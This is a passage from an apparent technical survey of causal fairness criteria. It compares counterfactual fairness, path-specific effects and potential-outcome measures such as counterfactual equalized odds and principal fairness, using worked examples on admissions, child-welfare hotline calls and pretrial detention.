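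Rosenblatt and Witter say that Level 3 "ostensibly" satisfies counterfactual fairness but not parity. Silva replies that this description is meaningless if the causal model is wrong. The objection is reasonable, because the test is good evidence that the model is wrong. The Level 2 result is much less informative, because any number that an analyst standardises within groups is likely to pass the test.

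### Why parity does not imply the criterion

Rosenblatt and Witter's other theorem, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, relies on a causal model built for the proof, with the predictor's own output as the background factor. They cite Nilforoshan and colleagues' proof that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already specified. The claim in their title, that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity, has spread more widely than this qualification. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence as established and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

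They should have been suspicious when they ranked 40 black male students by predicted grade and the Level 2 predictor put them in a very different order from two simple methods for achieving parity. They were surprised that algorithms fair under the same definitions could disagree so much about individuals. But whether a predictor is counterfactually fair depends on the causal model, and the simple methods count as fair only under the trivial model built for the proof, which is unrelated to how students get their grades.

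### Which group measure matches depends on how the data arose

Anthis and Veitch take a more careful approach, in which the matching group measure depends on why the protected attribute and the outcome are correlated. They assume that the correlation is "purely spurious". This means that, given a person's group, only the part of the record that the attribute doesn't affect carries information about the outcome. A counterfactually fair predictor uses just that part. They describe three situations:

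- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. The usable part of the record is then unrelated to race, so fair predictions satisfy demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** Sick people and people of higher social status are more likely to have a lab test, and the data cover only people who had one. Among these people, status is related to the usable part of the record only through the disease. Fair predictions therefore satisfy equalized odds.
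- **Selection on the predictors.** A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group. The usable part of the record is now related to group, but repayment depends on group only through that part. Fair predictions satisfy calibration, which means that people with the same prediction have the same repayment rate in each group.

They tested this on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute, after distorting the data in each of the three ways. The table shows the differences between groups for the counterfactually fair predictor.

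| Distortion | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the only difference close to zero is the one the theory predicts. This agrees with what Fawkes and colleagues found about selection. It also suggests that a fair predictor that violates parity may satisfy another group measure.

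Anthis and Veitch claim equivalence in both directions, so that satisfying the right group measure would also establish counterfactual fairness. This requires faithfulness between the attribute, the outcome and the prediction. Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but a poor one about predictors that engineers have adjusted until the groups match, because the adjustment is meant to cancel the group difference. Yet Anthis and Veitch recommend enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness, which can produce such predictors.

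### One person's two scores

Silva's counterexample, a score standardised within each group, has no confounding and no selection, so it isolates what is still missing. With μ and σ for each potential score's mean and standard deviation, every applicant has two potential predictions:

Ŷ(0) = (X(0) − μ₀) / σ₀ and Ŷ(1) = (X(1) − μ₁) / σ₁

Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores, so the mean squared difference between the two predictions is

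E[(Ŷ(1) − Ŷ(0))²] = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

Suppose scores average 640 in group 0 and 680 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 50 in both, and an applicant from group 0 scored 690. The table shows what that applicant would have scored in group 1.

| ρ | 2(1 − ρ) | Average score in group 1 | Standard deviation of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 730 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 725 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 705 | 43 |
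| 0 | 2 | 680 | 50 |
| −1 | 4 | 630 | 0 |

All five rows fit a lender's records equally well, and would fit data from a randomised experiment equally well. Silva compares the equations X = A + ε and X = A + ε_A. A person has the same error term in every group under the first equation, but a separate one for each group under the second. No experiment can distinguish the two equations, but X − A is a counterfactually fair prediction only under the first.

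When ρ is strictly between −1 and 1, changing the predictor doesn't help, because a person's score in one group doesn't rule out any score in the other. A predictor computed from the score and the group can then pass only if it treats everybody alike, for example by giving everyone the same number.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that each record corresponds to a single record in the other group, which in this example leaves only ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Generali Lince and colleagues built an artificial dataset that resembles the negative case, in which ability raises the recorded feature in one group and lowers it in the other. On this dataset, a standard method for demographic parity, which matches high values in one group with high values in the other, removed the whole gap between the groups but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness.

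*Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) derives bounds on the joint distribution that unconfoundedness leaves undetermined. At the upper bound, people with the same covariates keep their rank when the treatment changes. Covariates can narrow the bounds. If covariates that the attribute doesn't affect explained 80 per cent of the variance in each potential score, and in the same way, their correlation ρ would be at least 0.6 and their mean squared difference at most 0.8.

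Another response is to change the counterfactual. Generali Lince and colleagues' criterion is demographic parity among people of equal ability. It doesn't involve ρ, because they redraw everything else at random in the imagined world. They acknowledge that the standard counterfactual would keep the same person's luck. Their result also requires ability to be independent of the protected attribute and recoverable from the record.

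The untestable choice is now where to draw the line between ability and luck. If an analyst counted nothing as ability, the criterion would become ordinary demographic parity, and the standardised score would satisfy it for any value of ρ. Generali Lince and colleagues describe their result as a new perspective on the dispute over parity. It shows which kind of parity matters once people agree on what counts as ability, but it can't settle what should count.

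A coupling is a mathematical rule for pairing the records of two groups. According to *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025), definitions of counterfactual fairness rest on a coupling of people's actual and counterfactual records. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* proposes separating the choice of coupling from the parts of a causal model that experiments can test, so that analysts choose the coupling openly rather than pretend to estimate it. A lender could then report that its predictions are counterfactually fair if applicants would keep their rank, and how far the predictions are from fair if applicants would not.

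That would be more honest than simply claiming fairness, but it still wouldn't verify the claim, because ρ can't be learned from data. Under unconfoundedness, an auditor who finds a gap between groups can refute a claim of counterfactual fairness, but finding no gap isn't enough to confirm it. An auditor can confirm counterfactual fairness without knowing ρ only in special cases, chiefly when the predictor uses nothing that the protected attribute affects.

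## Separating permitted from forbidden causal paths

If a university could use nothing affected by an applicant's sex, it would have to ignore which department the person applied to, because men and women tend to choose different ones. The 1973 Berkeley admissions figures show how much it matters whether department is considered. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the numbers for the six largest departments.

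| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

The only large difference in admission rates within a department is in department A, where it favours women. Half of the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. When Freedman and colleagues recalculated the overall admission rates as if both sexes had applied to the same mix of departments, they got 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women.

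*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* treats the influence of sex through department choice as plainly not unfair. That conclusion seems hasty. Women may have avoided department A because it didn't interest them, or because teachers had steered them away from the subject. A department is also hard to get into partly because the university funds few places in it. Someone who doesn't blame the university for what schools did might still object if the university funded fewer places in the subjects that women choose.

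### Direct and indirect effects

Let A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women, let M be the department, and let D = 1 for admission. M(a) is the department an applicant would choose had their sex been a, and D(a, m) is the decision had their sex been a and their department m. Substituting M(a′) for m gives a nested potential outcome, D(a, M(a′)). For example, D(1, M(0)) is the decision if the university treated the applicant as a man but the applicant applied to the department they would have chosen as a woman.

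Direct effect = E[D(1, M(0)) − D(0, M(0))]

Indirect effect = E[D(1, M(1)) − D(1, M(0))]

The direct effect comes from changing how the university treats people while keeping their departments fixed, and the indirect effect comes from changing only their departments. Since D(a, M(a)) equals D(a), the two effects add up to the total effect, E[D(1) − D(0)].

Here is an invented university with two departments, where nothing else distinguishes the men from the women.

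| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to engineering | 20 | 80 |
| Admitted to engineering | 10 (50%) | 48 (60%) |
| Applied to English | 80 | 20 |
| Admitted to English | 16 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| Admitted in all | 26 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

We calculate E[D(1, M(0))] by combining men's admission rates with women's choices, which gives 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.28. The direct effect is 28 − 26 = 2 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 52 − 28 = 24 points.

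We could also apply women's admission rates to men's choices, which gives 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.44. The direct effect is then 52 − 44 = 8 points and the indirect effect is 18. Both calculations are correct. Engineering admits women at a rate 10 points lower than men's, so women lose more places if more of them apply there. Women suing over last year's decisions need the 2-point figure, which is based on the choices they made, while an official who hopes to attract women to engineering should worry about the 8-point figure.

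The same arithmetic on the Berkeley table gives a direct effect of almost exactly zero if departments are weighted by women's choices. If they are weighted by men's choices, the effect is 7 percentage points in women's favour, mostly because of department A. The common claim that Berkeley was slightly biased against men therefore depends on whose choices one uses.

### Rules for sorting the paths

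Counterfactual fairness forbids the attribute's total influence, so it would count the whole indirect effect against the university. It can also miss direct discrimination. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022), which aims to trace disparities to the mechanisms that produce them, gives the example of a startup where being a woman raises an employee's performance by one unit. The executive who sets salaries rewards performance but also adds one unit of pay for being a man. These effects cancel, so the salaries are counterfactually fair because everybody would earn the same had their sex been different. But a woman still earns less than a man who performs equally well.

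Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, sort paths by labelling some variables as "resolving". The protected attribute influences a resolving variable in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. For example, if department choice is resolving, sex may affect admission through it. A path from the attribute to the outcome that contains no resolving variable is "unresolved discrimination". They call this the sceptic's viewpoint because it treats a path as suspect until it is justified.

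Their benevolent viewpoint permits every path except those through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that reflects the attribute and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A predictor avoids proxy discrimination if Ŷ(w), the prediction had the proxy W been w, has the same distribution for every w. Deleting the proxy isn't always enough, because other variables, such as an interviewer's rating, may carry its influence. The predictor may then have to use the proxy to cancel that influence, as the car insurer had to use race.

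Labelling variables is simple but crude. If biased school marks push women out of engineering, treating department choice as a resolving variable also permits the effect of those marks. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that a full treatment would require judging every path, but consider this tedious in practice.

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along forbidden causal paths. They quote a US appeals court, which asked in 1996 whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". They read this as a question about D(1, M(0)). In other cases, some indirect paths are forbidden too. For example, a construction firm may use a strength test in hiring, even though sex affects the results, but may not consider how many children an applicant has.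 To measure such a path-specific effect, researchers change the attribute along the chosen paths and leave it at its actual value along all the others.

Their method looks for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the data among those in which the forbidden effect is zero or within set limits. They tried it on data about Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They let race affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. With no constraint, being African-American instead of white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, whereas dropping race reduced it to 64.0. They chose the permitted path for illustration, and the choice is lenient, because if police arrest black people more readily, prior convictions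 carry that difference into the prediction.

A new applicant's record comes from the actual world, not the fair one, so Nabi and Shpitser average over the variables that their constraint alters, which discards the information those variables carry about the individual. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, by Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam, corrects the variables instead. Suppose that teachers mark group 0 down by 4 points and that each point of the school mark adds half a point to a later test score. An applicant from group 0 with a mark of 70 and a test score of 50 gets a corrected mark of 74 and a corrected score of 52. The predictor uses the corrected values and treats the applicant as a member of group 1 on the direct path. The correction keeps any permitted effect of group on the test score.

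The correction keeps more information but requires stronger modelling assumptions. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that carrying information about an individual into the imagined world requires accounting explicitly for the unobserved factors. Adding 4 to every mark, or 40 points to every credit score in the loan model, assumes that everyone was affected equally.

### Splitting a disparity, and US discrimination law

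A raw gap can also contain differences that the attribute doesn't cause. One group of applicants may be older, for instance, without group membership having made them so. *Causal Fairness Analysis* therefore splits the gap, E[D | A = 1] − E[D | A = 0], into three parts:

Direct: E[D(1, M(0)) | A = 0] − E[D(0) | A = 0]

Indirect: E[D(1) | A = 0] − E[D(1, M(0)) | A = 0]

Spurious: E[D(1) | A = 1] − E[D(1) | A = 0]

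The terms in the middle cancel, so the parts add up to the gap. The direct and indirect parts describe what would change for members of group 0. The spurious part is the gap that would remain if everybody had belonged to group 1. Plečko and Bareinboim average the results of the two orders of calculation to avoid choosing between them. In the two-department example, that gives a direct part of 5 points, an indirect part of 21 and a spurious part of zero.

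They connect these parts to two doctrines of US law, as they described it in 2022. They match the direct part with disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse than a similarly situated person outside the protected group. The indirect and spurious parts correspond to disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group. The law may excuse such an impact as a business necessity if it arises from a factor relevant to the job. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this into a criterion that requires every part outside the business necessity set to be zero.

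Direct and indirect effects correspond only loosely to the legal categories of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Unintended discrimination usually falls under disparate impact, but an interviewer's unconscious dislike of a group produces a direct effect. An employer who picks a hiring test to keep a group out discriminates intentionally, but through an indirect effect.

In 2018 census data on US government employees, men earned about 14,000 dollars a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate a direct part of 9,980 dollars, an indirect part of 5,126 through family status, education and work, and a spurious part of −1,675. These add up only roughly to the gap. They take the direct part as evidence of disparate treatment, but it includes everything that didn't pass through a recorded variable. If the data lack something that affects pay, such as years out of work, its influence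 counts as direct.

### What the calculations assume

With recorded covariates X, the formula behind the two-department calculation is

E[D(a, M(a′))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[D | A = a, M = m, X = x] · P(M = m | A = a′, X = x) · P(X = x)

Besides consistency and overlap, which now has to hold for departments too, it relies on three independence conditions:

{D(a, m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X

D(a, m) ⊥ M | A = a, X

D(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | X, for a ≠ a′

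The first line is attribute unconfoundedness, extended to cover the department. The second is unconfoundedness of the intermediate variable, which means that among people of the same sex with the same record, the choice of department is unrelated to how they would fare in each one. If an experimenter could assign both sex and department at random, the random assignment would guarantee both conditions.

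The third condition, cross-world independence, relates the decision a person would receive as a man to the department the same person would choose as a woman. No one can be observed as both at once, so an experiment that assigns sex as a whole can neither create nor check this independence. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical", and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) reports that it remains controversial. Structural causal models with independent background factors imply it, but a rival framework from the statistician James Robins does not, because it restricts only potential outcomes within one world.

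The estimate of the direct effect depends heavily on the cross-world independence assumption. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives bounds on the direct effect that use only the other conditions. For the two-department university, these bounds run from −26 to +14 points, whereas the formula gives exactly 2. At the upper bound, engineering would admit, as men, all the people who would choose it as women.

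Andrews and Didelez also show how the assumption can fail when the other two hold. They imagine a gene that slows older people's walking if they don't have knee surgery, but has no separate effect on their quality of life. If they do have surgery, the gene doesn't affect their walking speed but causes bad scars, which affect their quality of life. Ordinary checks for confounding would not detect the problem, yet the formula for the direct effect of surgery can be wrong. In simulations with plausible values and a yes-or-no outcome, the error reached about 4 percentage points, a relative difference of almost 70 per cent.

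Another problem arises if sex affects something that influences both department and admission, such as which mathematics courses a person takes. D(1, m) then involves the courses the person would take as a man, and M(0) involves the courses they would take as a woman. Both sets of courses depend on the person's talent and interests, so cross-world independence fails even if the university records every course. This problem is probably common in fairness research, because sex and race begin to affect people's lives early.

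One way to avoid the cross-world assumption is to split the attribute into components that an experimenter could change separately, which gives "separable" effects. This works quite well for admissions. A woman chooses a department, and the experimenter then puts a man's name on her form. If the name affects only the decision, the resulting decision is her D(1, M(0)), observed in the real world. Such a split is harder to imagine for the census data, where colleagues and managers know the employee.

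Another approach replaces M(0) with a random draw from the departments that women choose. The same formula then holds without the cross-world condition. But the result describes what would happen if a lottery assigned people to departments, which is neither a policy universities intend nor the subject of applicants' complaints.

### A hidden cause of department choice and admission

The second condition can fail in a more ordinary way. In this invented example, half of 100 women and half of 100 men are well prepared in mathematics, but the records don't show which ones. Engineering admits 60 per cent of well-prepared applicants and 20 per cent of the rest, while English admits 30 per cent of everyone. Neither considers sex. Women apply to engineering only if they are well prepared, while men apply regardless of preparation.

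| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, well prepared | 24 admitted of 40 | 24 admitted of 40 |
| Engineering, others | none applied | 8 admitted of 40 |
| Engineering, as recorded | 60% | 40% |
| English, as recorded | 18 admitted of 60 (30%) | 6 admitted of 20 (30%) |

An auditor who applies men's recorded rates to women's choices gets 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 34 per cent. The university admitted 42 per cent of the women, so it appears to favour them by 8 points, even though the true direct effect is zero.

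The error can also hide discrimination. If engineering admitted only 40 per cent of well-prepared women, its recorded rates would be 40 per cent for both sexes and the auditor would find no direct effect, although women would have lost 8 places. In both versions men and women are equally well prepared overall, so attribute unconfoundedness holds. The error comes from comparing men and women within a department that they chose for different reasons. We can't tell from the admissions table whether Berkeley's department A, which admitted 82 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men, favoured women or attracted only unusually strong ones.

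Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses to a hidden cause. The analyst can try to measure it, calculate bounds on the forbidden effect, or constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect the data do identify. The third option limits the forbidden effect only if the added paths work in the same direction. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes computable, which they call "redefining success".

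### Who decides which paths are fair

The mathematics does not determine whether department choice is a fair path. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy is just a variable that is affected by the attribute and that the analyst has chosen to label a proxy. Critics can reasonably object that the moral question has been answered before the calculation starts. Using the same table, a university that labels department choice fair can report a direct effect of 2 points, while a campaigner who labels it unfair can report a total effect of 26 points.

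Supporters reply that the labels make this choice explicit and open to debate. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) leaves users of its method to list the forbidden paths, with the expectation that they will need advice from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. This is a good reply because other measures involve the same choice but leave it implicit. Demographic parity counts the whole gap as unfair, including any spurious part, and a comparison within departments treats everything that happened before people applied as permitted.

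Openly labeling paths as permitted or forbidden has limits. A single arrow from sex to department may combine real interest with discouragement, and one label has to cover both unless they were recorded separately. An institution can also try several sets of labels and publish the one that makes it look best. Choosing the labels before anyone sees the estimates would prevent that, and reporting each path's effect separately would let readers who disagree with the labels calculate their own total.

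## Fairness criteria based on what the decision would cause

The second family of criteria is based on what each possible decision would do to a person whose race or sex is held fixed. These criteria therefore don't require anyone to sort causal paths into fair and unfair ones, but they do depend on what would have happened under decisions that nobody made.

In the child welfare hotline example, let D = 1 if staff investigate a family after a call, and let Y = 1 if someone calls about the same family again within six months (a re-referral). Y = 1 is now the bad outcome. Suppose staff investigate a family in serious trouble and arrange help, and nobody needs to call again. The family's record then has Y = 0. A model trained on such records will rate similar families as low-risk, and staff who trust the model may ignore the next such family. Staff need to know Y(0), the outcome if they don't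 investigate.

Error rates have the same problem. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get tutors, and every tutored student passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will flag some boys who then pass because of their tutors. These boys are false positives on the recorded outcomes, so the model seems unfair to boys, although it has made no mistakes. The same happens if boys and girls are equally likely to get a tutor but tutoring helps only boys.

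A model can also look fair while doing harm. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulate a school district in which 60 per cent of the students in group 0 who need a tutor already get one, compared with 40 per cent in group 1. The district adopts a model that flags 80 per cent of the students who fail and 10 per cent of those who pass, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on recorded outcomes. The table shows what happens to 100 students in each group who would fail without a tutor, assuming tutoring always succeeds.

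| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a tutor and passed | 60 | 40 |
| Had no tutor and failed | 40 | 60 |
| Flagged among those who passed | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged among those who failed | 32 | 48 |
| Flagged in all | 38 | 52 |

If the district now gives tutors to exactly the students the model flags, the number of these students with a tutor falls from 60 to 38 in group 0 and rises from 40 to 52 in group 1. Group 0 loses tutors because the district had been helping it more. In the simulation, group 0 is worse off than before whenever tutoring rescues more than about half of the students who would otherwise fail.

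### Equalized odds and predictive parity with potential outcomes

Coston and colleagues propose replacing the recorded outcome with the potential outcome under a baseline decision, usually the decision not to intervene. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y(0) = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y(0) = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Of the families who would be re-referred without an investigation, the model must flag the same share in each group, and likewise for the families who wouldn't be. Counterfactual predictive parity turns the conditioning round:

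P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

Among flagged families, the share at risk of re-referral if not investigated must be the same in each group. The same must hold among unflagged families.

In lending and admissions, the uncertain outcome is the one that follows a positive decision, so the criteria use Y(1) instead. Nilforoshan and colleagues also apply the criteria to the decision itself. Counterfactual equalized odds then requires a college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who wouldn't. Their version of counterfactual predictive parity applies only to rejected applicants and requires that the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

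Satisfying equalized odds on recorded outcomes rarely guarantees the counterfactual version. Coston and colleagues proved that it does so only if a particular balance equation holds. The equation holds naturally if both groups have the same distributions of risk with and without intervention, the same distribution of predictions and the same rate of intervention, and if staff treat the groups alike at equal risk and equal predictions. Otherwise, its terms must cancel by coincidence. The theorem concerns the true distributions, so it holds even if there are hidden confounders.

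A fair prediction doesn't guarantee a fair decision either, because staff can ignore a score or combine it with other information. Mishler and colleagues show that counterfactual equalized odds carries over to decisions if, among people with the same Y(0), whatever else staff rely on is unrelated to both the score and the group. A call worker who trusts the score less for one race breaks this condition. Mishler and colleagues still prefer the criterion to demographic parity and predictive parity, which give no such guarantee even when staff follow the score exactly.

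### Estimating what would have happened without the decision

Nobody observes Y(0) for an investigated family. It can be estimated from the families whom staff left alone:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D = 0] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

The first step uses decision unconfoundedness and the second uses consistency. The only overlap needed is that each type of call has some chance of going uninvestigated. A counterfactual risk model is therefore an ordinary prediction model fitted only to uninvestigated calls.

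Testing the model on uninvestigated calls alone would not be enough, because those calls differ from the rest. Write μ₀(X) for E[Y | X, D = 0]. Since the prediction Ŷ depends only on X, the counterfactual true positive rate is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1) = E[Ŷ · μ₀(X)] / E[μ₀(X)]

Each family counts in proportion to its risk without an investigation. One could simply plug in an estimate of μ₀, but any error in that estimate would go straight into the result. Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate, which adds a correction:

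1. Set some of the data aside. On that part, fit a model μ̂₀(X) of the outcome among uninvestigated calls and a model π̂(X) of the propensity score, which here is the probability that staff investigate.
2. For every call in the rest of the data, compute φ = μ̂₀(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − π̂(X))] · (Y − μ̂₀(X)).
3. Use φ wherever the unknown Y(0) should appear. The true positive rate, for instance, is the sum of φ over flagged calls divided by the sum of φ over all calls.
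4. To use all the data, swap the two parts, repeat, and average the results. This is known as cross-fitting.

For an investigated call, φ is the model's prediction. For an uninvestigated call, φ also includes the model's error, scaled up to represent similar calls that staff did investigate.

In an invented example, staff receive 100 calls of one type and leave 40 uninvestigated. Of those 40 families, 20 are re-referred, so the true risk is 50 per cent. If the outcome model wrongly predicts 30 per cent, its errors on the 40 calls add up to 20 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.3 = 8. If the propensity model is right, each error gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, which adds 8 × 2.5 / 100 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and corrects the estimate to 50 per cent. If the outcome model is right but the propensity model is wrong, the errors add up to zero, so their weight doesn't matter and the estimate is still 50 per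 cent.

If both models are wrong, and the propensity model gives a weight of 2, the estimate is 46 per cent. The remaining bias of 4 points is the outcome model's 20-point error multiplied by the propensity model's relative error of one fifth. Because the two errors multiply, Mishler and colleagues can use flexible models whose errors shrink fairly slowly as the sample grows, and still get an estimate whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, like that of a simple average. But both models use only recorded covariates, so neither can correct for a hidden confounder.

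### Calls to the hotline in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues applied this to more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call came with over 1,000 features, including the allegations, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved. Researchers had previously predicted whether the county would later place a child outside the home. Placement is recorded only after an investigation, so it can't be used to estimate the risk without one. Coston and colleagues used re-referral within six months instead.

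They trained two random forests (models that average many decision trees). The ordinary model learned from the outcomes of all the calls, and the counterfactual model learned only from uninvestigated ones. The ordinary model did better against recorded outcomes, the two were about equal on uninvestigated calls, and the counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust estimates.

The racial comparison changed in a similar way. The counterfactual model seemed badly calibrated by race when it was evaluated against recorded outcomes. Calls about black families were more likely to lead to an investigation, which lowered those families' recorded rate of re-referral. The counterfactual model was well calibrated for both black and white families when it was evaluated with the doubly robust estimates, while the ordinary model underestimated risk for both.

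The doubly robust test isn't a neutral comparison of the models, because it relies on the same unconfoundedness assumption that justified training one of them on uninvestigated calls. Coston and colleagues therefore also checked the scores against social workers' later decisions about whether to offer services to a family and whether to remove a child. For each action, the AUROC in this table is the probability that a model ranks a random case where social workers took that action above a random case where they didn't, so guessing gives 0.50.

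| | Ordinary model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, child placed outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| AUROC, family accepted for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Placement cases flagged, if each model flags half of all calls | just over 50% | 73% |

The ordinary model does worse than guessing at identifying the families whom social workers later considered most in need. We would expect this if services had reduced re-referrals among those families. This comparison assumes that social workers judge risk competently. If they remove black children from their homes too readily, a model could score well by reproducing their bias, so the comparison is better evidence that the counterfactual model is accurate than that it is fair.

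### When a fairness correction backfires

The hotline data were already nearly balanced by race, so Coston and colleagues tested fairness corrections on artificial data for 100,000 people, in two groups with the same risk if untreated. Treatment cut the risk by 90 per cent in both groups, but 71 per cent of group 1 received it, compared with 40 per cent of group 0. They applied a standard correction that adjusts scores to equalize error rates on recorded outcomes. The table gives a version of the false negative rate for scores, which is the average of one minus the risk score among people with the bad outcome.

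| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before correction | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Recorded outcomes, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes if untreated, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes if untreated, after correction | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The correction removed a 2-point gap in the recorded figures but created a 6-point gap in the figures that matter for deciding whom to treat. It hurt group 0, which was already less likely to get treatment. Another method reweights the training data so that both groups have the same recorded rate of bad outcomes. It also created a difference between the groups in a risk that had been equal.

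The damage a correction does depends on how well the treatment works. When treatment removed only 70 per cent of the risk, the same adjustment left the two groups within a point of each other on this error rate, but raised it from about 0.50 to about 0.64 in both. The adjustment therefore did almost nothing for fairness and made the scores worse for both groups.

Mishler and colleagues' method aims to satisfy counterfactual equalized odds directly. It takes existing yes-or-no predictions and reverses some of them at random, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and original prediction. They tried it on 5,278 Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. Among defendants who would not have reoffended if released, COMPAS labelled an estimated 43 per cent of black defendants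 and 24 per cent of white defendants high-risk. Reversing 9 per cent of the labels changed these estimates to 39 and 42 per cent, mostly by marking more white defendants as high-risk.

These figures depend on unconfoundedness given only the COMPAS label, race, sex, age, number of prior crimes and seriousness of the charge. Judges see much more than these variables. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis to illustrate the method rather than as a finding about COMPAS.

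The two families are easy to confuse. *FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for checking clinical prediction models, compares error rates across groups defined by several attributes at once and uses the medical treatment as the causal variable. But it describes the results as how predictions would differ if patients were randomly assigned different identities, which is an effect of changing the attributes rather than the treatment.

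### Principal fairness

Counterfactual equalized odds uses one potential outcome. Imai and Jiang argue that two people with the same outcome under release may still differ in what detention would do to them, and that a judge may have good reason to treat them differently. A principal stratum is a set of people who share the same pair of potential outcomes, (Y(0), Y(1)). Principal fairness requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute within every stratum:

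D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1)

The judge detains (D = 1) or releases (D = 0) arrested people before trial, and Y = 1 again means a new crime. This gives four strata. Imai and Jiang's invented example has 500 people in each group.

| Stratum | Commits a new crime | Detained, group 0 | Detained, group 1 | Detention rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Whether detained or released | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
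| Preventable | Only if released | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | Only if detained | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Safe | In neither case | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness but not counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released (the dangerous and the preventable), the judge detains 190 of 290 in group 0 (66 per cent) and 160 of 260 in group 1 (62 per cent). The rates differ because a larger share of these people are dangerous in group 0, and the judge detains dangerous people more often than preventable people.

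The judge's decisions also fail the usual group measures. The judge detains 50 per cent of group 0 and 44 per cent of group 1. Among people who go on to commit a crime, the judge had detained 60 per cent of those in group 0 and 50 per cent of those in group 1. If both groups had the same mix of strata, principal fairness would imply demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and counterfactual equalized odds for the judge's decisions. Principal fairness also implies counterfactual equalized odds if nobody can commit a crime while detained, because Y(1) is then zero for everyone and the strata depend only on Y(0).

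The judge in this example treats the groups equally but does not make very sensible decisions. Detention prevents a new crime only in the preventable stratum, yet the judge is much more likely to detain people in the dangerous stratum, who will offend anyway. Principal fairness does not rule this out, because it compares groups within each stratum and does not compare the strata with each other. It also depends on the chosen outcome, so a judge could be fair with respect to new crimes but unfair with respect to failing to appear in court.

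### Recovering the strata from court records

No record shows which stratum a person belongs to. Imai and Jiang get round this by assuming decision unconfoundedness and monotonicity, Y(1) ≤ Y(0), which rules out the backlash stratum. Let m_d(a) be the adjusted crime rate in group a under decision d:

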